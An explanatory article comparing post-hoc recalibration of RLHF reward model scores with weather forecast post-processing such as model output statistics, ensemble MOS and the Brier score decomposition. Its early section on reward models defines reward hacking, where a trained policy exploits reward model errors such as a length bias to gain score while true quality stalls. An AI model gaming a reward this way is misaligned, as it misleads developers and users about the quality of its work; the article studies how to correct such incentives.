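# Recalibrating learned rewards after training compared with fixing the model

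## Forecast models, reward models and the places a correction can be applied

A reward model is a learned function that gives each response from an AI system a numerical score, which estimates how highly people would rate that response. Developers use the scores to train language models, choose among candidate responses and compare finished systems. Some errors in the scores are systematic. For instance, a reward model may score long answers higher than they deserve. A developer who finds such an error can adjust the scores with a statistical rule and leave the reward model unchanged, or retrain either the reward model or the system that learned from it.

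Weather services have faced a similar choice for more than fifty years. Their large computer models make systematic errors, and the services both improve the models and correct the output. Meteorologists call the correction post-processing. It uses a rule fitted to past errors to adjust the output and leaves the model unchanged. Recalibration is a form of post-processing that maps scores or probabilities to new ones that better match what happens. The parallel with reward models is close, with one large difference. Unlike a forecast, which does not change the weather, a reward score can change the system it scores, because training pushes that system towards whatever scores well.

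### How a weather model produces a forecast

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and computes how wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation from each new state until it reaches the forecast hour. The starting point, called the "analysis", is a best estimate of current conditions, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining the latest observations with a recent forecast, according to its *Integrated Forecasting System*. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) traces forecast errors to mistakes in this starting point (which grow as the forecast runs), to mistakes at the model's boundaries and to faults in the model's structure. A cumulus cloud, for example, is often less than a kilometre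 wide, too small for the grid, so the model uses a simplified formula for the average effect of clouds on a box. If the formula is slightly off, this structural fault will tend to produce errors in the same direction whenever the same conditions return.

The result is systematic error, which anyone with a record of past forecasts can measure. Haiden, Sandu and colleagues report in *Addressing biases in near-surface forecasts* that in the winter of 2017/18, ECMWF's forecasts for three days ahead put night-time temperatures 0.5 to 1 °C too low across large parts of Europe. This was partly because the model produced too little cloud. Frassoni, Reynolds and colleagues (2023) found in *Systematic Errors in Weather and Climate Models* that finer, kilometre-scale grids had removed some long-standing model errors but not others. ECMWF now runs an AI model alongside its physics-based one, and Lakatos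 (2026) notes in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* that both often show systematic errors and need post-processing.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Most reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with higher reward scores. The language model being adjusted is called the policy. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response.

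People are asked to compare answers because choosing the better of two is much easier than writing an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second response, which is more up to date and also many times longer, and the label does not record which of these was the reason. A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs can easily learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

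To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a 50% probability, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with its last layer changed to output a single number. Training adjusts it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The true reward is the quality that the scores are supposed to track, which nobody observes directly.

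The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Adding ten points to the reward for every response to a prompt would change no predicted preference, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons cannot determine the scale's zero point.

In the last stage the optimiser looks for a policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is a reference policy, usually the language model as it stood after the first stage, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. The constant β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains, trainers apply the penalty by subtracting from each response's reward β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A response that training has made ten times as likely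 therefore loses about 2.3β. Trainers use the penalty because the reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy close to that training data.

This trade-off has an exact solution, which actual training only approximates:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

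The best policy multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The odds between any two responses are therefore multiplied by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β). A small β makes this factor very large even for modest differences in reward.

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-N sampling, also known as reranking, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats this method and reinforcement learning as the two typical ways of optimising a reward score.

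Both methods create incentives, in the sense that the training or selection rule favours certain behaviour under a given reward. The term doesn't imply that the policy wants anything. Best-of-N sampling, for example, never changes the policy's parameters, but it still creates an incentive towards long answers if the selection rule keeps picking them.

Reward hacking occurs when the favoured behaviour gains score by exploiting the reward model's errors while true reward stalls or falls. Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons in its data and still be open to reward hacking, because an optimiser concentrates on the responses with the highest scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it.

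### Calibration and order

A forecast is calibrated (meteorologists also say reliable) when its stated values agree with what happens. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, defines a different property, resolution, as the ability to sort events into groups with different distributions of outcomes. If it rains on 30% of days in a town and a forecaster announces a 30% chance every morning, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated over the long run but have no resolution, because they are the same for wet and dry days. Conversely, if it rained on every day with a stated chance of 40% and on no day with a stated chance of 60%, the forecasts would be badly calibrated but would still separate wet days from dry ones perfectly. Zhu and Ebert accordingly treat reliability and resolution as independent attributes.

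A raw reward score is awkward to check for calibration because its scale has no fixed zero, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. The Bradley–Terry probability is easier to check because one can collect the pairs in which the reward model gives the first response a 70% chance of winning and count how often annotators prefer that response.

Suppose there are 200 such pairs. In 100 of them the first response is longer, and annotators prefer it 45 times. In the other 100 it is shorter, and they prefer it 95 times. That makes 140 wins out of 200, exactly 70%, so the errors in the two halves cancel and the model passes the check. Yet in 55 of the first 100 pairs, the reward model scores the response that annotators rejected higher.

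A recalibration rule whose only input is the 70% figure has to give all 200 pairs the same correction. Raising or lowering the figure for every pair would make the average wrong and still leave both groups with the same figure. To correct the groups separately, the rule also needs some other fact about the responses, in this case their length.

### Three places for a correction

Where a correction is applied matters as much as how it changes the scores. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a short one with a true reward of 2 and a long one with a true reward of 1, because its extra paragraphs are padding. The reward model scores long answers two points too high, so it gives the short answer 2 and the long one 3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those scores give the long answer a 73% chance of being preferred, while the true rewards give it 27%. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in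 *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, describe this sort of error in the same way, as a sound score plus a bonus that depends only on a measurable feature such as length.

Suppose also that the reference policy writes each answer half the time and that β is 0.5. If training on the uncorrected scores reaches the optimum, it multiplies the odds of the long answer by e², or about 7.4, and the policy writes the long answer 88% of the time.

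The developer may instead apply the correction last, to the scores that go into a report. Subtracting two points from every long answer lowers its reported score from 3 to the correct value of 1. The policy still writes long answers 88% of the time, because it was trained on the uncorrected scores. The correction can still be well worth making for the report's readers. In one of their experiments, Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank 184 existing language models and corrected the scores for length. A correction like that can move a wordy model down the table without changing what it writes. Ordinary weather post-processing is also this kind of correction, since it gives the public a better temperature forecast without affecting the atmosphere. The distinction is a little less clear when people act on the report. If a company uses the ranking to decide which model to release, the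 ranking has become a selection rule, and correcting it can change which model the company chooses.

The second place to apply a correction is between the reward model and the optimiser. The reward model still outputs 3 for the long answer, but a rule subtracts the two points before the optimiser receives the score. The long answer now trails by one point instead of leading by one, the odds shift by a factor of e^(−2), and the trained policy writes it about 12% of the time. The same reversal occurs in best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. Four draws from the reference policy include at least one long answer 94% of the time, and with uncorrected scores the system returns a long answer in all of those cases. With corrected scores, it returns a long answer only when all four are long, which happens about 6% of the time.

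Huang and colleagues tested this use as well. For each of roughly 60,000 instructions, they took five sampled responses, corrected the reward scores for length, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They then trained language models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy from comparisons without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. A correction applied here does not always change the incentive, though. If the rule took two points off every answer, the gap between long and short answers would stay at one point and the share of long answers would stay at 88%.

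The remaining option is to retrain the reward model or the policy. Huang and colleagues describe several versions from other researchers, including fine-tuning on data designed to counter a bias and redesigning the reward model to produce separate outputs for length and quality. If the retraining succeeds, the reward model itself scores the two answers 2 and 1, so for this pair the optimiser receives the same scores as it would after the subtraction. The results can differ on other prompts. For example, someone who asks for a complete proof may need a long answer, and a flat deduction for length would score that answer too low. A retrained reward model can in principle learn when length is useful, provided that its new comparisons include both cases where length helps and cases where it does not. Retraining the reward model does not by itself change a policy that has already learned from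 the old scores. The developer also has to optimise that policy again or train it directly, e.g. on examples of concise answers.

Weather services also make repairs of this deeper kind. In May 2026 ECMWF (2026) began using a revised treatment of convection, the rising of warm moist air that causes thunderstorms, in its physics-based model to reduce rainfall that stayed too long in one spot. AI weather models, which forecast too much drizzle, offer an even closer parallel. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) traces the fault to their training data, ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that itself contains too much drizzle. In that work, retraining ECMWF's AI model on satellite observations of rain reduced the bias.

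## How weather services correct forecasts: model output statistics and ensemble recalibration

The main American weather model of the late 1960s could not forecast the afternoon temperature in a particular city. Its grid points were about 340 km apart over the United States (Glahn, *Operational NWP Postprocessing*), and its lowest layer of air was about 500 metres deep. It computed winds, pressure patterns and some moisture, and somebody had to translate those into a chance of rain at an airport or a maximum temperature downtown. The Weather Bureau (later the National Weather Service) came to use regression equations for much of this translation, and the same equations corrected the model's systematic errors. Correction became their main use as models improved and began to forecast surface temperature directly.

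The standard method is model output statistics (MOS). Developers fit a regression of observed weather on a numerical model's past forecasts and other predictors, then apply the fitted equation to each new forecast.

### Building a MOS equation

Developers first archive the forecasts from each model run for every lead time (the number of hours ahead). They need the forecasts as issued because the regression has to capture the model's mistakes. In *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts*, Kalnay recommends at least several years of forecasts from a model that has changed as little as possible.

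Next, the developers pair each forecast with what a weather station recorded at the hour it was for. The model's values lie on a grid, so the developers interpolate them to the station. They keep the lead times separate because forecasts for tomorrow and for three days ahead have different errors. The National Weather Service also fits separate equations for the warm and cool halves of the year.

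Developers then choose predictors, which need not come from the model. *What is MOS?*, a page from NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, lists earlier observations and facts about geography and climate alongside the model's forecasts. Developers usually use forward selection, starting with the candidate that explains the most variation in the observed weather on its own, then repeatedly adding the one that explains the most remaining variation. They stop when another predictor would contribute very little or the equation has reached a set length. Kalnay gives 10 to 20 predictors as typical.

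The resulting equation has the form

Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ,

where Y is the corrected forecast and the Xs are the predictors. Least squares sets the coefficients, which means that the developers pick the values that make the sum of squared errors over the archive as small as possible. To produce today's forecast, they put today's values of the predictors into the equation.

With so many candidate predictors, an equation can fit chance patterns in the archive. Kalnay therefore advises having far more cases than predictors. The recommended test is to fit the equation on 90% of the data, check it on the other 10%, and repeat this with a different tenth each time.

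A made-up example shows why the extra predictors matter. Suppose that the equation for one town is

maximum = 2 + 0.7 × model temperature + 0.2 × temperature observed at dawn + 0.1 × normal maximum for the date,

with everything in °C. On two days the model forecasts 20 °C and the normal maximum is 19 °C. The first day has a dawn temperature of 8 °C, so the equation gives 19.5 °C. On the second day it was already 14 °C at dawn, and the equation gives 20.7 °C. A rule whose only input was the model's 20 °C would have to return the same number for both days, just as a rule based only on the 70% preference figure could not treat long and short responses differently.

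Which predictors are useful depends on the quantity being forecast. In the 1969 equation for rain in the first six hours of the forecast, developers offered the local frequency of rain as a candidate, but the selection procedure never picked it, though it did pick whether rain had fallen in the previous 12 hours. For maximum temperature, the time of year mattered a lot. Early equations ran too warm in some months and too cold in others, and adding a sine and a cosine of the day of the year removed most of that error, as Dallavalle recounts in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*.

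Regression can also produce probabilities. The developers code each wet day as 1 and each dry day as 0 and fit the equation as before. If it rained on 30 of 100 days with the same predictor values, the prediction with the smallest squared error for those days is 0.3, the frequency of rain. However, a linear equation's output has no upper or lower limit, and Dallavalle notes that the method could give a chance of rain below zero or above 100%.

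The fit also accounts for the model's loss of skill at longer lead times. A forecast made far enough ahead is unrelated to the actual weather, but its temperatures may still vary around the seasonal normal with the same variance, v, as real temperatures. The forecast error is then the difference between two unrelated quantities, so its variance is 2v, whereas forecasting the normal every day would give an error variance of only v. A regression fitted to a long archive of such forecasts gives the model's temperature a coefficient near zero, so the corrected forecast stays close to the normal.

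MOS can remove a large share of the error at short range. Kalnay reports a comparison of 24-hour temperature forecasts for eight American stations in July and August 1997. The raw model's root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) was 5.36 °C, and the MOS error was 2.29 °C. The MOS equations used more than ten predictors and were fitted to several years of data. A simpler scheme, which used only the model's temperature forecast and updated its coefficients after each day's observation, reduced the error to 3.07 °C, about three-quarters of the improvement that MOS achieved. The comparison covers only two summer months, but it suggests that much of the raw error was simple and repetitive.

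### Perfect prog and the first operational forecasts

An older method, perfect prog (short for "perfect prognosis"), fits relations only between observations. Developers might find that when the observed humidity above a town exceeds 80%, it rains 70% of the time. They then take tomorrow's humidity from a forecast and treat it as an observation. If the forecast humidity exceeds 80%, they announce a 70% chance of rain.

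But humidity forecasts are sometimes wrong, so it might rain on only 50% of the days when the model predicts humidity above 80%. A MOS equation fitted to past forecasts would give a calibrated probability of about 50%, while perfect prog would still give 70%. According to Glahn, perfect prog worked reasonably well for temperature but not for probabilities.

*50 Years of Model Interpretation at the Meteorological Development Laboratory* (Glahn, 2022) describes a 1948 test in which William Klein of the Weather Bureau met the same difficulty, before computer forecasts were in routine use. Klein related five-day winter rainfall in the Tennessee Valley to maps of the air flow about 3 km up. His method put rainfall in the right category about two-thirds of the time when he used observed maps, but only about a quarter of the time when he used maps that forecasters had drawn in advance, which was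 worse than an official forecaster did. The relation between air flow and rain was sound, but it didn't allow for errors in the forecast maps.

Perfect prog needs no archive of a model's forecasts, so developers can use decades of observations, and when a better model arrives they can put its output straight into the old equations. The Weather Bureau did this in March 1970 with Klein's temperature equations, which by then covered 131 cities. The forecasts became about as accurate as those meteorologists made by hand at the national centre, and on 1 April they replaced the hand-made chart. MOS equations, by contrast, are fitted to the errors of one particular model, so a model upgrade can make them outdated.

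Harry Glahn, also at the Weather Bureau, thought that the equations should be fitted to actual forecasts. But the national centre kept changing its model, and nobody was saving the output for this purpose. Glahn and Dale Lowry therefore adapted two existing models into a small one for the eastern United States, with grid points a quarter as far apart, and built an archive of its output. The first forecasts based on the archive went out in June 1968 and gave surface winds at 105 stations. The equation for each wind component used only a constant and the two components of the wind implied by the model's pressure pattern. Rain probabilities for the eastern states followed in February 1969.

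In January 1972, rain probabilities from model output statistics (MOS) went nationwide and replaced the chart drawn by forecasters at the national centre. In a year-long test beforehand, the MOS equations had outperformed the national centre's forecasters and done about as well as local forecasters, except in the earliest 12-hour period, when the local forecasters were better.

In December 1972, Glahn and Lowry published the paper that defined model output statistics (MOS). It covered the probability of rain, surface wind, maximum temperature, cloud amount and the chance that any precipitation would be frozen. The weather service was already sending out the MOS forecasts of wind, rain and frozen precipitation by teletype and fax. Glahn and Lowry concluded that the technique was useful.

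Their detailed results were more mixed. About 200 past cases per station were enough for usable wind equations. Rain needed more data than any single station had, so they fitted one equation to the pooled data from all stations. Wind speeds calculated from separate forecasts of the east–west and north–south components were too low on average, which they fixed by giving speed its own equation. The temperature forecasts were about as accurate as Klein's perfect-prog forecasts but less accurate than the official ones. Some bias also remained, and Glahn and Lowry suspected that it was partly due to changes to the numerical model during the archive period.

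### Why raw ensembles are often too narrow

A single forecast, even a well-corrected one, doesn't show how uncertain today's weather is. Since the 1990s, weather services have therefore run ensembles, which are sets of model runs with varied starting conditions or physics. The forecast should be more reliable when the runs stay close together than when they spread apart.

Raw ensembles estimate that uncertainty poorly, though, and their spread is usually too narrow. Vannitsem and colleagues attribute this to errors in the model and to starting conditions that don't properly represent the real uncertainty. Errors shared by the whole ensemble are especially harmful. If a model tends to make nights too cold, every run is likely to have the same fault, so the runs can agree closely and all be wrong.

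In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues studied a five-member ensemble that the University of Washington ran over the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000. All five runs used the same regional model but started from different large-scale analyses. Three of those analyses came from the same American centre, and the pressure forecasts based on them were highly correlated with one another, at 0.93 to 0.97 over one training period.

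A rank histogram shows whether an ensemble has the right spread. When the five members of a forecast are sorted from lowest to highest, the observation falls in one of six slots: below all the members, in one of the four gaps between them, or above them all. If the observation behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the members, each slot is equally likely. Over many forecasts, each slot should then collect about a sixth of the observations, making the histogram of counts roughly flat. If the ensemble is too narrow, too many observations land in the end slots and the histogram is U-shaped. If it is too warm, the observations pile up at the low end.

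The range of a five-member ensemble should contain the observed value 66.7% of the time, because four of the six equally likely slots lie inside it. In the Washington ensemble, the range contained the observed pressure 53.9% of the time and the observed temperature only 28.7% of the time.

A poor ensemble can still produce a nearly flat histogram. If the ensemble is too narrow in winter and too wide in summer, its histogram is U-shaped in winter and humped in summer, and the two shapes can nearly cancel out over the whole year.

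Removing each member's average error did not solve the problem when Gneiting and colleagues tried it as a baseline. They fitted a separate straight line to each member's past forecasts. For pressure, this made the average of the members slightly more accurate. But it also pulled the members closer together and made the ensemble much more overconfident, so that its range now contained the observation only 40.7% of the time.

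### Ensemble MOS

Gneiting and colleagues proposed to correct the centre and the spread together. Their method, ensemble model output statistics or ensemble MOS, replaces the set of forecasts with a normal distribution:

N(a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, c + dS²).

The first expression in the brackets is the mean of the distribution, a weighted sum of the m ensemble members X₁ to Xₘ plus a constant that helps to remove bias. The second is the variance, which depends on S², the variance of the ensemble on that day. The constant c adds uncertainty that the ensemble misses, and d sets how much the forecast's variance changes with the ensemble's. If past spread was unrelated to past errors, the fitted value of d is close to zero.

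An ordinary regression could also produce a distribution by using its average squared error as the variance of every forecast. The distribution's width would be about right over a whole season, but too wide on easily predicted days and too narrow on difficult ones. The dS² term is included so that the variance can differ between those days.

Here is a case with simple numbers. An ensemble's mean temperature is 18 °C and its variance is 1. Its members are interchangeable, so the equation uses only their mean, with a = 1, b = 0.9, c = 2 and d = 1.5. Then

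corrected mean = 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2 °C,

corrected variance = 2 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.5.

The correction raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.87 °C. If the raw ensemble is treated as a normal distribution, 20 °C is two standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of exceeding it is about 2%. After the correction, 20 °C is 2.8 °C above the mean but only about 1.5 standard deviations, so the chance is about 7%. The corrected forecast is cooler, but a temperature above 20 °C is about three times as likely. Correcting only the mean would have cut the chance to about 0.3%.

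### Choosing the coefficients with the CRPS

To fit the coefficients, developers need a measure of how good a whole distribution was once a single temperature has been observed. Gneiting and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(t) − H(t − y)]² dt.

F(t) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be t or lower, and y is the observed outcome. H(t − y) is 0 for values of t below y and 1 from y upwards, which is the forecast someone with perfect foresight would have made. The CRPS adds up the squared difference between F(t) and H(t − y) over all values of t, so lower is better. It has the same units as the weather variable. If the forecast is a single number rather than a distribution, the CRPS is the absolute error.

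The score is also "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. A distribution that is too narrow or too wide worsens the average score.

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution:

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (y − μ)/σ.

Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. In the example above, if the temperature turns out to be 18 °C, the raw forecast scores 0.23 and the corrected one 0.57, so the correction has made the forecast worse that day. If the temperature is 16 °C, the raw forecast scores 1.45 and the corrected one 0.73. The fitting procedure searches for the coefficients with the lowest average score over the training data, even if they make the forecast worse on some days in exchange for larger improvements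 on others.

The usual alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the past observations most probable. For a given forecast width, its penalty grows with the square of the error, whereas the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the error when the error is large. A few large errors can therefore make the distributions fitted by maximum likelihood too wide. For temperature, Gneiting and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain 66.7% of observations contained 72.7% with maximum likelihood and 68.6% with the CRPS. The CRPS intervals were also narrower.

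### What ensemble MOS gained

The experiment used 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure and surface temperature. For each day, Gneiting and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the 40 most recent days that had both forecasts and observations. They had tried training periods of 19 to 62 days for pressure. Errors fell sharply as the period lengthened to about 30 days, stayed level until about 45 and then rose slowly, presumably because the model's biases change with the seasons. The test covered the 39 days between 24 April and 30 June 2000 on which the ensemble ran.

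| Forecast | Root-mean-square error of the mean | Observations inside the 66.7% interval | Average interval width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (millibars), raw ensemble | 2.73 | 53.9% | 3.93 | 1.61 |
| Pressure, members corrected for bias | 2.69 | 40.7% | 2.77 | 1.66 |
| Pressure, ensemble MOS | 2.48 | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.39 |
| Temperature (°C), raw ensemble | 3.18 | 28.7% | 2.55 | 2.07 |
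| Temperature, members corrected for bias | 2.95 | 31.1% | 2.44 | 1.89 |
| Temperature, ensemble MOS | 2.91 | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.61 |

For pressure, ensemble MOS had a root-mean-square error 9% lower than the raw ensemble mean's and a mean absolute error 7% lower. Both errors were also lower than those of the mean of the bias-corrected members, by about 8% and 5%. (The paper's abstract gives the 9% and 7% as gains over the bias-corrected ensemble, but in its table they are gains over the raw ensemble.) Ensemble MOS also had a lower CRPS than the bias-corrected ensemble, by 16% for pressure and 15% for temperature.

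For temperature, once the members had been corrected for bias, ensemble MOS reduced the error of the mean by only about 1%. Nearly all of its 15% advantage in CRPS must therefore have come from representing uncertainty better. The most obvious change is that the intervals became more than twice as wide.

The experiment also included a baseline that ignored the ensemble and used only the average and spread of pressures observed over the training period. Its intervals contained 67.0% of the observations, which is almost perfect calibration. But they were 11.83 millibars wide, and the CRPS was 3.32, more than twice that of ensemble MOS. Gneiting and colleagues describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp (narrow) as possible while keeping them calibrated.

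Recalibration can narrow a forecast as well as widen it. On 25 May 2000, the five members' pressure forecasts for Hope Airport in British Columbia ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars. The ensemble MOS interval was 1007.3 to 1011.9, and the observed pressure fell inside it. Over the previous 40 days of data, the ensemble's spread had been only weakly related to its errors, so the fitted value of d was practically zero and the spread had almost no effect on the interval's width. The interval was narrower than the raw ensemble's range in 28% of the pressure forecasts.

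A small weight in that forecast doesn't show that a run is inaccurate, since the run may only be repeating another one. One of the three runs from the same American centre got a weight of −0.16, as if higher pressure in that run were evidence of lower pressure at the airport, because the three runs were so alike that the regression could hardly separate their contributions. When Gneiting and colleagues required all weights to be zero or more, two of the three runs dropped out of the pressure forecasts and the accuracy barely changed.

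Thirty-nine days of weather in one region is a small sample, even with thousands of observations, because neighbouring stations under the same weather system tend to have similar errors. The method treats each variable and location separately, so it does not reproduce how weather at neighbouring places varies together. A normal distribution suits temperature and pressure much better than rain, which is often exactly zero and never negative.

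Later work has dealt with some of this by changing the distribution. For rain, *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses ensemble MOS with a skewed distribution that can assign a nonzero probability to no rain. The method serves there as a baseline for AI ensembles. Lakatos applies it to ECMWF's 50-member ensemble, and *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) calls it well established in operational forecasting.

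Other extensions again allow a wide choice of predictors, as MOS did from the start. The basic version for wind gusts in *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) uses only the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's gust forecasts. An extended version can also use location, time of year and forecasts of other weather variables. It selects predictors by boosting, which repeatedly makes a small adjustment to the coefficient of whichever predictor improves the fit most.

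### Other methods

Bayesian model averaging puts a separate bell curve around each member's corrected forecast and adds the curves, giving more weight to members that have recently done well. The sum can have several peaks. If half the runs put a storm over a city and half put it out at sea, the forecast can show two likely wind speeds, whereas the normal distribution in ensemble MOS would put its single peak between them. Gneiting and colleagues thought one peak was good enough for a five-member ensemble but pointed to Bayesian model averaging as an option for larger ones.

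According to *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025), the advantage of quantile regression is that developers don't have to choose the shape of the distribution in advance. They fit a separate equation for each percentile they want. For the 90th percentile, for example, a tenth of the observations should fall above the equation's values. Because the equations are fitted separately, they can cross and put the 90th percentile below the 80th. Vannitsem and colleagues mention sorting the percentiles afterwards as a simple remedy.

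A quantile regression forest replaces the equations with many decision trees. Each tree divides the archive by a series of tests, such as whether the forecast temperature is above 15 °C and whether the wind is westerly, until it reaches small groups of similar cases. A new forecast goes through the same tests in every tree, and the observations from the groups it reaches form the predicted distribution. Forests can fit nonlinear relations, but they cannot predict a value higher than any in the archive. This is a serious drawback for record heat or rainfall, so some versions add a fitted distribution to predict beyond that range. Analog methods are similar, but they search directly for the past forecasts most like today's and use what happened on those days.

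The isotonic method introduced in *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) assumes only that the chance of the outcome exceeding any given threshold does not fall as the forecast rises. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes a special case called EasyUQ, which turns a single-number forecast into a full distribution. Of all the sets of distributions that satisfy the assumption, EasyUQ uses the one with the lowest average CRPS on the data, and it has no settings to tune.

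Suppose that it rained on 30 of the 100 days with a stated chance of 20%, and on 25 of the 100 days with a stated chance of 30%. The observed frequencies are in the wrong order, so the isotonic fit pools the two groups and gives both a chance of 27.5%. An isotonic fit for a yes-or-no event like this can merge two forecasts but never reverse their order, whereas MOS equations with extra predictors can. For example, an equation that includes dawn temperature can raise the forecast for a day with a warm dawn above one that was originally higher.

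Neural networks can replace the linear equations in ensemble MOS. Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, trained a network to output the parameters of the forecast distribution by minimising the average CRPS. The inputs can include forecasts of many weather variables and the station's coordinates, and the network can learn nonlinear relations and interactions without anyone specifying them. One network can also serve all stations. *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) still used this design as its benchmark and described it as highly competitive.

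*Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) identifies the need for a larger training set as the approach's biggest disadvantage, because a more complex network has more weights to estimate. Ensemble MOS for the Washington ensemble had only eight coefficients, which Gneiting and colleagues could fit to 40 days of forecasts.

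## What a correction of outputs cannot supply

A weather service can often correct a forecast's poor calibration using a few coefficients and a record of past errors. Resolution, the separation of wet days from dry ones, is much harder to improve this way. For probability forecasts, this limit is exact and has a short algebraic proof.

### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score measures the error of probability forecasts for a yes-or-no event such as rain. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones, the score is the average of (p − y)² over the forecasts. Zero is perfect and lower is better. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split this score into terms for reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

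To derive them, sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group k contains a share wₖ of all the forecasts. Its stated probability is pₖ, and it rains on a fraction fₖ of its days. Within the group,

average of (pₖ − y)² = (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ).

The first part is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which stays the same whatever probability the forecaster states. To deal with the second part, *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses the law of total variance: the variance of all the outcomes equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' frequencies. If it rains on a fraction f of all days, the total variance is f(1 − f). Averaging over the groups then gives

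Brier score = Σwₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σwₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

= reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Despite its name, the reliability term measures calibration error, so it is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecast. The uncertainty term depends only on how often it rains.

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of rain on half of all days and a 30% chance on the other half. It rains on 70% of the days in the first group and 10% in the second, or 40% of all days. Both stated probabilities are 0.2 too high, so the reliability term is 0.2² = 0.04. Both observed frequencies are 0.3 away from the overall 0.4, so the resolution term is 0.3² = 0.09. The uncertainty term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the score is 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.19.

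Recalibration replaces 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.3 with 0.1, which removes the reliability term and brings the score to 0.15, the lowest that relabelling can achieve. A one-to-one map changes the label on each group but leaves the same days in it, with the same frequency of rain, so resolution stays at 0.09. The map doesn't have to preserve the order of the forecasts. Toth, Talagrand and Zhu (2006), in *The attributes of forecast systems*, imagine a system that predicts "heavy snow" before every rainy day and "light snow" before every dry one. Anyone with a record of its forecasts can work out the translation.

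A map that merges groups can worsen the forecasts' score. If it turned both 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.4, the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but their resolution would be zero and their score would rise to 0.24.

A second model also divides the days into two equal groups, but it rains on 80% of the days in one group and never in the other. Once calibrated, this model scores 0.08. If its stated probabilities were 0.2 too high, it would score 0.12 and still beat the recalibrated first model. A large enough calibration error can reverse the ranking, though. If the second model stated 50% for the rainy group and 30% for the dry one, it would score 0.17.

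Recalibration is still useful to people who rely on the forecasts. For example, suppose a farmer can cover a crop for 20 euros and loses 100 euros if rain falls on it uncovered. The farmer should cover the crop whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. With forecasts of 90% and 30%, the farmer covers it every day, which costs 20 euros a day. With the recalibrated forecasts of 70% and 10%, the farmer leaves it uncovered on half the days and loses an average of 10 euros on each of them, so the average cost falls to 15 euros a day. With the second model, once calibrated, the cost would be 10 euros a day.

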